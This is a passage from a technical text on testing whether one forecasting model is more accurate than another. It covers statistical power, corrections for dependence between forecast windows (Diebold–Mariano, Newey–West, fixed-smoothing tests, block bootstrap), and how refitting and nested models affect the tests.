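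In the 40-window example, $\sigma_d$ is 0.285, so detecting a gap of 0.10 nats takes 64 windows. With 40, the power is about 60%. An underpowered test also overestimates, on average, the gaps it detects, because only samples with a large enough estimated gap reach significance. If the true gap were 0.10 nats and many analysts each ran this test with 40 windows, the significant estimates would average about 0.13 nats.

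In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) studied how much data is needed to compare mean squared errors. Ashley simulated pairs of forecast-error series with equal true mean squared errors and recorded how far apart the sample values had to be for the difference to be significant. The table gives the required ratio of the larger sample value to the smaller for normal errors with no serial correlation.

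| Number of forecasts | Errors of the two models uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 80 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 160 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

A model that lowers mean squared error by 20%, or RMSE by about 11%, produces a ratio of 1.25. Even 160 forecasts aren't enough for that ratio to be significant if the errors are uncorrelated, but 80 are enough if their correlation is 0.9. Ashley's test is one-sided, and a model whose true ratio equals the threshold would reach it only about half the time, so a careful design needs more forecasts than the table suggests. Real forecast errors are often serially correlated too. Ashley concludes that detecting a 20% reduction typically takes more than 100 forecasts. According to *Non-nested Model Selection/Validation*, past work typically reserved 5 to 20 periods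 for testing, too few to detect even reductions of 20% to 30%.

A test can be underpowered even with hundreds of forecasts if the gap is small. In the S&P 500 comparison, the differences in squared error had a standard deviation of about 1,830, 23 times their mean. If the true gap equalled the observed one, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 4,160 trading days, or more than 16 years, but Sitaula and Opitz had less than four years of test data.

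### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good. In the unpaired version of the 40-window example, the interval ran from −0.30 to 0.50 nats, which is consistent with no difference or with a large difference in either direction. Sitaula and Opitz attribute their own non-significant result to a lack of statistical power and don't conclude that the neural networks match persistence.

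The interval is more informative than the test result. For the LSTM ensemble, it excludes an RMSE more than 0.34 index points (0.6%) better than persistence, but not one 3.4% worse. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that this ensemble has no large advantage in forecasting the next day's close, but poor evidence about whether it is less accurate than persistence. The results are similar for a second ensemble, of three-layer RNNs. Its RMSE was 53.71, with a p-value of 0.250, and the same conversion gives an interval from 0.39 points better than persistence to 1.48 points worse.

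To claim that two models are equally good for practical purposes, an analyst has to choose in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. If a forecaster of the S&P 500 decided that a gap of up to 1% of RMSE, or 0.53 points, didn't matter, the LSTM ensemble would fail this test because its interval extends to 1.82. It would also fail to show an improvement, so the comparison would be inconclusive.

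A user can still act on the ranking when the difference isn't significant. The economist Kunst observes that significance tests have become customary in forecast comparisons, and that this may have led many people to doubt a comparison's recommendation in such cases. That doubt is reasonable when deciding whether to publish a claim that one model is better. But an operator who has to pick one of two models tonight, with equal costs and no other information, should pick the one with the better average score even if the p-value is 0.4. Significance matters more when switching is expensive. An operator with a working system might reasonably want the whole interval to lie above the gain needed to cover the cost of replacing it.

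## Correcting the test for dependence between windows

The paired test assumes that windows are independent. If a model that does better in one window tends to do better in the next, the average gap between the models varies more by chance than the test allows for, and the analyst finds significant differences too often.

Neighbouring windows can resemble each other for several reasons, and the simplest is overlap. In Neupane's household benchmark, 30-day forecasts started seven days apart, so each window shared 23 days with the next, and windows four origins apart still shared two days. Models fitted at neighbouring origins also share most of their training data, so a parameter that is too high at one origin is probably too high at the next. Some conditions, such as recessions, also last a long time, so a model that forecasts well during them may score better for several quarters in a row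 even if its forecast windows don't overlap.

### How far the correlation reaches

Even the best possible forecast misses by whatever happens after the origin. If demand follows a random walk, a three-day-ahead error is the sum of three daily shocks. Errors from origins one day apart have two of those shocks in common, so their correlation is 2/3. It falls to 1/3 at two days apart and to zero at three. In general, the error of an optimal $h$-step forecast is

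$$e_{t+h} = \varepsilon_{t+h} + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t+h-1} + \dots + \theta_{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is an unpredictable shock and each $\theta$ is the strength with which an earlier shock carries forward. Errors $h$ or more steps apart share no shocks, so the correlation stops after lag $h-1$. The original Diebold–Mariano test assumes that score differences behave the same way. If the origin moves forward several steps at a time, the limit in windows is $h$ divided by the step size, rounded up, minus one. For Neupane's windows that is four.

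Real score differences are often correlated at longer lags. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), which describes a software package for these tests, gives three reasons: the forecasts may not be optimal, parameter estimation adds dependence, and the models may be misspecified. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) adds that volatile periods cluster, which makes differences in squared error correlated at longer lags.

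Dependence can also make a test reject too rarely. Shin and Schor simulated a process in which a forecast of zero and the mean of the last $R$ observations have the same expected squared error. Successive means share almost all their data, so even for one-step forecasts the score differences are correlated up to lag $R-1$. But many of these correlations are negative, and for large $R$ the variance of the average difference is only about two-thirds of what independence would imply. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, a test that ignored the correlation rejected a true null hypothesis 2.5% of the time instead of 5%.

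### The long-run variance

The variance of an average depends on the covariances between all pairs of values. Let $\gamma_k$ be the covariance between score differences $k$ windows apart, so that $\gamma_0$ is their ordinary variance. Among $n$ windows there are $n-k$ pairs at distance $k$, and each pair counts twice, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\gamma_k\right] \approx \frac{\omega^2}{n}, \qquad \omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

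The quantity $\omega^2$ is the long-run variance. The correct standard error is $\omega/\sqrt n$, which equals the ordinary one only if the covariances add up to zero.

In the earlier example, 40 windows gave a mean difference of 0.10 nats and a t-statistic of 2.22. Suppose the differences follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$, which means that each difference carries over a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one's deviation from the mean. Then $\gamma_k = \gamma_0\phi^k$, and summing the series gives

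$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0\,\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, the variance of the mean triples, so the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.078 and the t-statistic falls to 1.28. The p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.20, and the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25 nats. The table uses the same formula for other values of $\phi$. Its last column gives the share of true null hypotheses that a nominal 5% test with many windows would reject if the analyst ignored the correlation.

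| Coefficient $\phi$ | Variance of the mean multiplied by | Corrected t-statistic | Equivalent independent windows | False rejections without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.22 | 40 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.81 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.28 | 13 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.74 | 4 | 51% |

The required sample size grows by the same factor. Detecting a true gap of 0.10 nats with 80% power takes 64 windows if they are independent and 192 if $\phi=0.5$.

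In practice the analyst doesn't know $\phi$, or even whether the differences follow an autoregression, and has to estimate $\omega^2$ from the differences. The methods below do this differently, and their results can differ widely when there are few windows.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test takes the series of score differences and the horizon, and adds up the sample autocovariances to lag $h-1$:

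$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

The analyst compares the test statistic with a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, points out that regressing the differences on a constant gives the same statistic if the standard error allows for autocorrelation. Adding an explanatory variable to the regression, such as a recession indicator, tests whether the differences depend on that variable.

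The test was designed to compare forecasts rather than the models behind them, and it requires only that the differences be covariance stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same over time. Diebold argues that this is often a reasonable approximation, partly because when a crisis raises both models' errors, the increases can cancel out in the difference. The analyst can also check the assumption by plotting the differences and looking for trends and breaks. If A forecasts better throughout the first half of the record and B throughout the second, the average difference doesn't describe either half.

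In small samples the variance estimate is too low. The sample autocovariances measure deviations from the sample mean, which removes some of the variation. If the differences are in fact uncorrelated, the expected value of $\hat\omega^2$ is the true value multiplied by

$$\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}.$$

The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction multiplies the DM statistic by the square root of this factor and uses a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For one-step forecasts this gives the ordinary paired t-test. With 25 forecasts at horizon 12, the correction cuts the statistic almost in half.

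The small-sample correction can change a result even when the record is fairly long. In *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors*, Sato and Matsuda (2026) compared three ways of turning weather-model output into wind forecasts for 154 sites in Japan. Forecasts started daily and ran for 15 days, so those up to 14 days apart overlapped, and the tests used 14 lags. Sato and Matsuda first averaged the scores over all sites and lead times for each starting day, which reduced about 3.2 million cases to roughly 350 differences per comparison. All nine tests were significant. The weakest had a statistic of 2.03 and a p-value of 0.043, using normal critical values. The small-sample correction lowers that statistic to about 1.95, just short of significance. The main result remains significant, because the new method's lead on log score over its closest rival had a statistic of 24.71.

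### Negative variance estimates

The Diebold–Mariano variance estimate can be negative. At horizon 2, for example, it is negative whenever the sample correlation between successive differences is below −0.5. The estimate then has no real square root, so the test statistic can't be computed.

The variance estimate is often negative when the horizon is long relative to the number of forecasts. Harvey and colleagues simulated uncorrelated errors from two equally accurate forecasters and applied the test for horizon 6. The estimate was negative in 42% of samples with 8 forecasts, 22% with 16, 9% with 32 and 2% with 64. In another simulation, modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, about a third of the estimates were negative with 21 forecasts at horizon 12.

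Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and so rejects the null hypothesis. With 16 uncorrelated forecasts at horizon 6, Harvey and colleagues found that this made a nominal 10% test reject 34% of the time when the forecasters were equally good. Treating a negative estimate as a non-rejection lowered the rate to 12%, but the test then can't detect a difference in those samples, even when one forecaster is much better. An analyst who gets a negative estimate should use a method that can't produce one. It is best to choose that method before seeing any results, because switching only when the first test fails gives the analyst a second chance to find significance.

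### Newey–West and the choice of bandwidth

The Newey–West estimator gives distant lags less weight:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_k.$$

These weights, called the Bartlett kernel, guarantee that the estimate is never negative. The analyst has to choose the bandwidth $M$. A common rule is $4(n/100)^{2/9}$, rounded up, which gives 4 for 40 forecasts and 7 for 1,000. Some papers and programs define the weights as $1-k/(M+1)$ instead, so a bandwidth of 4 here is 3 under their convention.

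A small bandwidth misses part of the dependence. In the example with $\phi=0.5$, the true long-run variance is 3 times the ordinary variance. With the exact autocovariances, the formula gives only 2.06 times at $M=4$ and 2.56 times at $M=9$. The t-statistic at $M=4$ would be 1.55 instead of 1.28. A large bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because it adds up many autocovariances that the analyst can estimate only roughly, and a normal critical value doesn't account for that noise.

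### Fixed-smoothing tests

Fixed-smoothing tests accept a noisy variance estimate and raise the critical value to match. For the Bartlett kernel, this is called the fixed-b approach, where $b = M/n$ is the bandwidth as a share of the sample. The test statistic is the same as Newey–West's, but the 5% critical value becomes

$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3.$$

The package uses a bandwidth of $1.3\sqrt n$, rounded up. For 40 forecasts that is 9, and the critical value is 2.64.

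The cosine test estimates the long-run variance from slow waves in the differences. For each of $B$ waves, the analyst computes

$$\hat\lambda_j = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\cos\left(\pi j\,\frac{t-\frac12}{n}\right), \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\hat\lambda_j^2.$$

The wave $j=1$ compares the beginning of the record with the end, and waves with higher $j$ measure faster swings. The persistent swings that make the average unreliable also make these coefficients large, so each squared coefficient is a rough estimate of $\omega^2$. An average of $B$ of them behaves like a sample variance with $B$ degrees of freedom, so the critical value comes from a t distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. The package sets $B$ to $0.4n^{2/3}$, rounded down. With 40 forecasts, $B$ is 4 and the critical value is 2.78. If $\phi=0.5$, the estimate from those four waves averages about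 92% of the long-run variance, compared with 69% for Newey–West with a bandwidth of 4. Using more waves would make the estimate steadier, but the added waves measure faster swings and miss more of the persistence.

The periodogram test does the same with sines and cosines that complete $m$ or fewer cycles over the record. Each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine, so the critical value comes from a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. Economists usually set $m$ to $n^{1/3}$, rounded down. Harvey and colleagues recommend this test for forecasts more than one step ahead. With 16 uncorrelated forecasts at horizon 6, they found that the test at the nominal 10% level rejected a true null hypothesis 9% of the time. After they adjusted both tests to the same false-rejection rate, it detected a real difference in 63% of samples, compared with 44% for the Diebold–Mariano test that treats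 negative estimates as non-rejections.

The periodogram test loses power unnecessarily on one-step forecasts. In samples of 16, it detected a real difference 66% of the time, compared with 82% for the corrected Diebold–Mariano test. It can also reject too often when the sample is very small. With only 8 strongly correlated forecasts at horizon 6, using the usual two frequencies gave 24% false rejections instead of 10%, and using one frequency brought the rate back to 10%.

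### What the corrections change

Shin and Schor applied these tests to the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared its forecasts of current-quarter US output growth with a forecast of no change, using squared errors for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The table shows their statistics and the 5% critical values for each method. It also shows how often each method rejected a true null hypothesis in one of their simulations, at horizon 12 and a nominal 5% level. The last row uses averages over five blocks of forecasts, a method explained below.

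| Test | Setting for 40 quarters | Statistic | Critical value | False rejections, 25 forecasts | False rejections, 75 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | no lags | 2.79 | 1.96 | 33.9% | 14.8% |
| Diebold–Mariano, corrected | no lags | 2.76 | 2.02 | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| Newey–West | bandwidth 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Fixed-b | bandwidth 9 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Cosine | 4 waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
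| Periodogram | 3 frequencies | 1.98 | 2.45 | not tested | not tested |
| Block means | 5 blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | 5.6% | 3.9% |

The three standard tests reject the hypothesis that the survey and the no-change forecast are equally accurate, and the other four don't. Differences between the statistics explain only part of the disagreement. The fixed-b statistic is slightly higher than the Newey–West one, but its critical value is much higher. Even at a bandwidth of 4, the fixed-b critical value would be 2.26, just above the Newey–West statistic of 2.24. Shin and Schor found that the fixed-b test rejects only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3, and they recommend checking a range of bandwidths. By contrast, their test of year-ahead unemployment forecasts from 1987 to 1996 was significant at every bandwidth they tried.

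They also advise trusting the fixed-smoothing tests when the two groups disagree, and the simulation supports this advice. The simulated score differences were correlated only up to lag 11, as the original test assumes for horizon 12. The test still rejected 33.9% of the time, because 25 values are far too few to estimate 11 autocovariances well. Raising the bandwidth alone doesn't solve this. The false-rejection rate was 17.7% when Shin and Schor combined the larger fixed-b bandwidth with a normal critical value, and 6.4% when they used the same statistic with the fixed-b critical value.

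The survey was probably still better than a no-change forecast, but ten years of quarterly data weren't enough to establish it. The cosine test's p-value is 0.14, which is weak evidence in the survey's favour. For the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the periodogram statistic for the same comparison is 5.21, far above its critical value of 2.31.

Correcting the test cannot add information to a short record. In another of the simulations, one forecaster was better than the other. After Shin and Schor adjusted the tests to the same false-rejection rate, none of them detected the difference more than 13% of the time with 75 one-step forecasts. With 1,000, the cosine test detected it 81% of the time and the original Diebold–Mariano test 75%, so using the safer test did not reduce power there.

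### Block means and the block bootstrap

Block means are the simplest way to allow for dependence. The analyst divides the record into a few long stretches, averages the score differences within each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages. This method doesn't require estimating autocovariances, but the blocks must be long enough to be nearly independent. In the example with $\phi=0.5$, the averages of adjacent blocks have a correlation of 0.21 with four windows per block and 0.10 with eight.

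Long blocks leave few averages to test, which raises the t-statistic needed for significance to 2.78 with five blocks and 12.7 with two. In the simulation with 1,000 one-step forecasts, the test detected the real difference 19% of the time with two blocks, 57% with five and 71% with ten. But with 25 forecasts at horizon 12, each of the ten blocks held two or three forecasts, and the false-rejection rate rose to 10.9%.

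Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, which draws single windows, a block bootstrap draws blocks of neighbouring windows and joins them until the resample is as long as the original record. It can give an interval for any summary of the scores, including those with no simple formula for a standard error.

*Flowz* (Vercellino, 2026) used this method to test a model that learns the errors of simple stock-price forecasts. The study covered 24 American stocks, with 104 origins ten trading days apart and forecasts up to 160 days ahead. Windows up to 15 origins apart therefore overlapped, and each block contained 16 origins. Every resample used the same origins for all stocks, which preserved the effect of market-wide shocks. For one kind of baseline forecast, the model's CRPS at horizons of 40 to 160 days was 8.44 points better than a simpler normal correction's, with an interval from 7.73 to 9.21.

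That interval is probably too narrow, because the 104 origins fill only 6.5 blocks of 16. Vercellino acknowledges that, because of overlap and shared shocks, they carry less information than 104 independent origins would. For an average, this kind of bootstrap gives nearly the same variance as Newey–West with a bandwidth equal to the block length, so the fixed-b formula can be used to estimate roughly how much wider the interval should be. With a bandwidth of 16 and 104 origins, the answer is about a quarter.

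Block length also matters. If the correlation between windows falls linearly as their overlap shrinks, blocks that just span the overlap capture only two-thirds of the long-run variance, because neighbouring windows often fall in different blocks and resampling removes their correlation. Blocks twice as long would capture five-sixths, but fewer of them fit into the record. Allowing for both problems would widen Vercellino's interval by about half, to roughly 7.3 to 9.6. The model's advantage in this comparison would remain statistically significant, but a one-point advantage with the same original interval width would not.

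### Why rank and sign tests don't help

An analyst who distrusts these variance estimates can use a test that doesn't need one. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, studied demand models that train on individual customers or products and then forecast the total. They compared a standard model with repaired versions using the corrected Diebold–Mariano test on percentage errors pooled over several origins, then checked the result with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test across the origins.

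The Wilcoxon and sign tests assume independent windows, as the t-test does. If the score differences are normally distributed with $\phi=0.5$, the signs of neighbouring differences have a correlation of 1/3, and the variance of the number of wins is 2.3 times what the sign test assumes. With many windows and a nominal 5% level, the sign test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 20% of the time, the Wilcoxon test 25% and the t-test 26%. The sign test is a little less sensitive to the correlation because it discards the sizes of the differences, but it still rejects far too often. Agreement between the t-test and either alternative is therefore not evidence that dependence is harmless.

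Pooling the steps from several origins can also cause a problem if the analyst stacks the differences one origin after another. The last step from one origin then comes just before the first step from the next, so a lag in the stacked series no longer corresponds to a fixed distance in time, and $h-1$ lags may not cover the overlap. Averaging the steps within each origin first, as Sato and Matsuda did, avoids this. Islam and Mohammed's conclusion hardly depends on the test, though, because the difference in error is so large. On data from the M5 retail competition, the standard model missed the total by 99.8%, while one repaired version missed it by 12.6% on average over ten origins.

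### Spacing the windows apart

The analyst can also reduce dependence when designing the evaluation, by moving the forecast origin forward at least one full window each time. Neupane's 359-day test period had room for 11 separate 30-day windows instead of 48 overlapping ones. The loss of information is much smaller than the drop in the number of windows, because both designs score nearly the same days.

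Removing the overlap doesn't remove the dependence caused by lasting conditions. To reduce that dependence, the analyst has to leave gaps between windows, which does discard data. The table shows the effect of these gaps in the 40-window example with $\phi=0.5$. The false-rejection rates are approximate and apply to an ordinary t-test on the remaining windows.

| Windows kept | Number | Correlation between neighbours | True standard error (nats) | False rejections | Smallest significant gap (nats) |
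|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 26% | 0.09 |
| Every second | 20 | 0.25 | 0.082 | 13% | 0.13 |
| Every fourth | 10 | 0.06 | 0.096 | 7% | 0.20 |
| Every eighth | 5 | 0.004 | 0.128 | 5% | 0.35 |

Keeping every second window raises the true standard error by only 5%, because each discarded window largely repeated its neighbours. Keeping every fourth raises it by 23% and makes the ordinary t-test nearly valid. The smallest significant gap rises from 0.09 to 0.20 nats, but the lower figure came from a test that rejects far too often. The cosine test on all 40 windows would need a gap of about 0.21 nats, so spacing loses almost no sensitivity by comparison. With 400 windows, the cosine test is more sensitive because its critical value falls to 2.08, while keeping only every fourth window still raises the standard error by 23%.

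Spacing out the windows makes most sense when each one requires a lot of computation, for instance because the analyst has to retrain a large model at every origin. The same amount of computation then provides more information if the origins are spread farther apart over a longer history. If the forecasts already exist, it is usually better to keep them all and use a fixed-smoothing test.

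## What the test compares when models are refitted

When an analyst refits two models at every origin, a significant score difference could be evidence about the forecasts themselves, the methods that produced them or the underlying models, even if the standard error is correct. A method is a model together with its fitting procedure and the length of its estimation window. Comparing the underlying models requires asking how well each would forecast with its best parameters, which are unknown.

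The answers can differ even in a simple case. Suppose daily demand averages 0.2 GW above an official baseline, with independent daily noise that has a standard deviation of 1 GW. Model A forecasts the excess over the baseline as its average over the last $m$ days, and model B always forecasts zero. B's bias adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to its expected squared error. A is unbiased, but estimating the average from $m$ days adds $1/m$. With a 10-day window B is better by 0.06, with 25 days they tie, and with 100 days A is better by 0.03. At its best parameter, A would forecast 0.2 every day, and its expected squared error would be 0.04 lower than B's. So A is the better model, but B forecasts better when only ten days of data are available. If both models forecast a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 GW, the gaps in expected mean log-likelihood are half as large and the rankings are the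 same.

### Should models be compared out of sample at all?

The Diebold–Mariano test takes forecasts as given, so it works even for surveys, market prices and proprietary models that the analyst can't inspect. But Diebold argues that someone who can run both models and wants to know which is better should fit them to the whole record and penalise the more complex one. Forecasting from successive origins wastes data, because the early fits use only part of the record and the first stretch is never scored.

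For a linear regression with normal errors, $k$ parameters and $T$ observations, the two usual criteria multiply the in-sample mean squared error (MSE) by a penalty:

$$\text{AIC: } e^{2k/T}\times\text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC: } T^{k/T}\times\text{MSE}.$$

With 200 observations and five parameters, the Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 5% and the Schwarz criterion (SIC, also called BIC) adds 14%. The analyst chooses the model with the lower result. Diebold still finds out-of-sample comparisons useful for showing when a model forecast well, for instance in recessions. Even then, the analyst needs the data as first published, because statistical agencies later revise many economic series.

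In reply, Hansen and Timmermann's *Comment* (2015) defends out-of-sample tests on the grounds that trying many models is less likely to produce a misleading result in them. On average, each useless predictor added to a model lowers the sum of squared errors by one noise variance in the data used for fitting and raises it by the same amount in new data. With 50 observations and a noise variance of 1, four useless predictors lower the expected sum from 50 to 46 in sample and raise it from 50 to 54 out of sample.

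Hansen and Timmermann then simulated a search for predictors when the true model had none. They set a margin of victory that a single four-predictor model would reach 5% of the time in sample. To have the same chance out of sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 possible choices of four predictors from 20. In sample, a search over 25 candidate predictors beat the margin more than 70% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample tests have little power to detect a nonzero coefficient, and they recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

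Diebold is right about stable models with a known likelihood. But most forecasters have to choose a method, and they want to measure its accuracy including the error from estimating its parameters. The relationships in the data may also change. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, consider this possibility the strongest argument for out-of-sample tests, which can detect changes in predictive ability that full-sample tests miss.

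### Allowing for estimation error

An analyst can use out-of-sample forecasts to compare models at their best parameters, but the standard error then has to allow for the fact that the parameters were estimates. West worked out the correction in 1996. For a single parameter, the formula that Clark and McCracken give reduces to

$$\Omega = \omega^2 + 2\lambda_1 F C + \lambda_2 F^2 V.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the long-run variance of the score differences at the best parameter, and $V$ is the variance due to estimation. $C$ is the covariance between the two sources of noise, and $F$ is the rate at which the expected score difference changes as the parameter moves away from its best value. The multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on how the analyst refits. If the number of forecasts equals the number of observations in the first fit, $\lambda_2$ is 0.61 for an expanding window, 0.67 for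 a rolling one and 1 for a model fitted only once.

The extra terms disappear if $F$ is zero, which usually happens when the analyst fits and scores a model by the same measure, because a small change from the best parameter then doesn't affect the expected score. For models that aren't nested, this means fitting by maximum likelihood when scoring by mean log-likelihood, and by least squares when scoring by RMSE. The extra terms are also negligible when there are few forecasts compared with the data used for fitting.

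The test can reject far too often when models are fitted by one criterion and scored by another. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, simulated pairs of models that would be equally accurate at their best parameters, and scored them by squared error. With 100 observations in the first fit and 200 forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level rejected 4.5% of the time when they fitted the models by least squares. The rate was 21.6% for lasso and ridge regression, which shrink coefficients towards zero, and 40.4% for instrumental variables, which use only part of the variation in each predictor. Many machine-learning models use penalties like the lasso's, so the test can also reject too often when comparing their RMSEs.

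### Why nested models break the test

One model is nested in another if fixing some of the larger model's parameters produces the smaller one. Model B is nested in model A because setting A's average to zero gives B. An autoregression with constant error variance is nested in the same autoregression with stochastic volatility.

Suppose that demand's true excess over the baseline is zero. At their best parameters, A and B then make identical forecasts, so every score difference is exactly zero and so is the variance. Shin and Schor list a positive long-run variance among the conditions for the test. In practice A's estimated average, $\bar y$, is never exactly zero, and the difference in squared error is

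$$d = y^2 - (y-\bar y)^2 = 2y\bar y - \bar y^2.$$

As the estimation window grows, $\bar y$ approaches zero, and so do the mean and standard deviation of $d$. The test statistic becomes a ratio of two numbers approaching zero and no longer follows a normal distribution. It also tends to favour B, because A estimates a parameter it doesn't need, which gives $d$ a mean of $-1/m$. Inoue and Rossi point out that the same thing can happen with models that aren't nested. If each has a different useless predictor, both make the same forecast at their best parameter values.

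Clark and McCracken's solution for linear regressions is to divide the sum of the differences, instead of their average, by the larger model's mean squared error. This statistic has a stable but unusual distribution, which they simulate. For one-step forecasts the procedure is:

1. Fit both models to the whole record. Keep the smaller model's fitted values and the larger model's residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and add it to the fitted value. This produces an artificial series in which the extra predictors are useless.
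3. Repeat the whole out-of-sample evaluation on the artificial series and compute the statistic.
4. Do this many times, and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the real statistic is above the 95th percentile of the artificial ones.

Clark and West proposed a simpler adjustment in 2007 that adds the squared gap between the two forecasts back to $d$. In the example this leaves $2y\bar y$. When the true excess is zero, this has mean zero and a normal critical value is approximately right. But if the true excess is 0.2 GW and A uses ten days, the adjusted difference averages +0.08 even though A's forecasts are worse by 0.06. A significant result would therefore show that demand differs from the baseline, but not that A forecasts it better. Hansen and Timmermann add that compensating larger models this way weakens the protection against searching through many of them.

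### Testing methods with a fixed-length window

In 2006 Giacomini and White proposed testing the methods instead of the models. The analyst refits both models on a rolling window of fixed length, so estimation error doesn't shrink to zero as the number of forecasts grows. Nested models therefore keep making different forecasts, and the variance of the score difference stays positive. The null hypothesis is that the two methods, as fitted, have equal expected scores. In the demand example, this hypothesis is true with a 25-day window.

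This approach doesn't cover expanding windows, because estimation error vanishes as the data accumulate and nested forecasts converge again. Diebold suggests that the resulting drift in the score differences may be small enough to ignore, but nested forecasts would still converge. The theory also assumes that the estimation window is short compared with the number of forecasts, and Clark and McCracken found little evidence on how short it needs to be.

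Amisano and Giacomini apply the same idea to log scores. Their statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d_w}{\hat\omega_w/\sqrt n}, \qquad d_{w,i} = w(z_i)\left[\ln p_{A,i}(y_i)-\ln p_{B,i}(y_i)\right],$$

where $z_i$ is the outcome standardised by the mean and standard deviation of its estimation window, $w$ is a weight that the analyst chooses, and $\hat\omega_w^2$ estimates the long-run variance of the weighted differences. With $w=1$, this is the Diebold–Mariano statistic on log scores, and the score stays proper.

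The test works with any fitting procedure, and the choice of procedure can affect how the models rank. Amisano and Giacomini compared linear models of US inflation with Markov-switching models, whose parameters jump between a few regimes. They fitted both kinds by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods, and the Markov-switching model fitted by maximum likelihood produced the best density forecasts.

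Applied studies often run several of these tests side by side. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) repeats Diebold's warning and then adds the Clark–West and Giacomini–White tests as robustness checks. It is reassuring when the two tests agree, but they can disagree without either being wrong. In the ten-day example, the Clark–West test should eventually favour A and the Giacomini–White test B.

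### Which objections affect the usual test

Giacomini and White's main null hypothesis is stronger than equal average scores. It requires the expected difference to be zero at every origin, given everything known at the time. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that this is generally false for squared error. If the forecasts are $f_A$ and $f_B$, then

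$$d = (y-f_B)^2-(y-f_A)^2 = (f_A-f_B)(2y-f_A-f_B).$$

Both forecasts are known at the origin, so if they differ, the expected value of $d$ is zero only if the expected outcome is halfway between them. With a 25-day window, A and B have equal expected squared errors only on average across days. For them to be equal every day, demand's true excess would have to be half of A's latest average, but it is always 0.2 GW. B has the lower expected squared error on a day when A forecasts 0.5 GW, and A has the lower one on a day when it forecasts 0.3 GW.

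The exceptions are contrived. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, built one by making each value depend on half the average of the previous $R$ values. On real data, Zhu and Timmermann compared a constant forecast of American inflation with an autoregression, both refitted on ten-year windows. The Giacomini–White statistic was an insignificant 1.45. A test of whether the outcome was on average halfway between the two forecasts, given the latest error of that midpoint, gave a statistic of 4.56.

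As Zhu and Timmermann note, this theorem doesn't affect the test most studies use, whose null hypothesis is only that the average difference is zero. It does mean that analysts can't skip the correction for dependence. They could if the conditional hypothesis were true, because one-step score differences would then be uncorrelated, but that hypothesis is usually false.

Even the corrected test can reject too often when the errors are very skewed. In one of their simulations, with 200 forecasts and a ten-observation window, the shortcut had a false rejection rate of 17.1% at the 5% level, and the Diebold–Mariano test with Newey–West standard errors had a rate of 14.5%. A t-test on the averages of two long blocks had a rate of 5.1%, but it has little power with so few blocks. When the errors were only mildly skewed, the Diebold–Mariano rate was 6.2%.

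McCracken's own objections do concern the average difference. The simulations of one-step forecasts use the same process as the demand example, with the true excess set so that the two methods tie. The table shows how often a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level rejected the true hypothesis of a tie when A used 25 observations.

| How A was fitted | Horizon | 25 forecasts | 175 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
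|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on the first 25 observations | 1 | 15% | 39% | 70% |
| At every origin, on the latest 25 | 1 | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Once, on the first 25 observations | 12 | 28% | 46% | 73% |
| At every origin, on the latest 25 | 12 | 20% | 9% | 7% |

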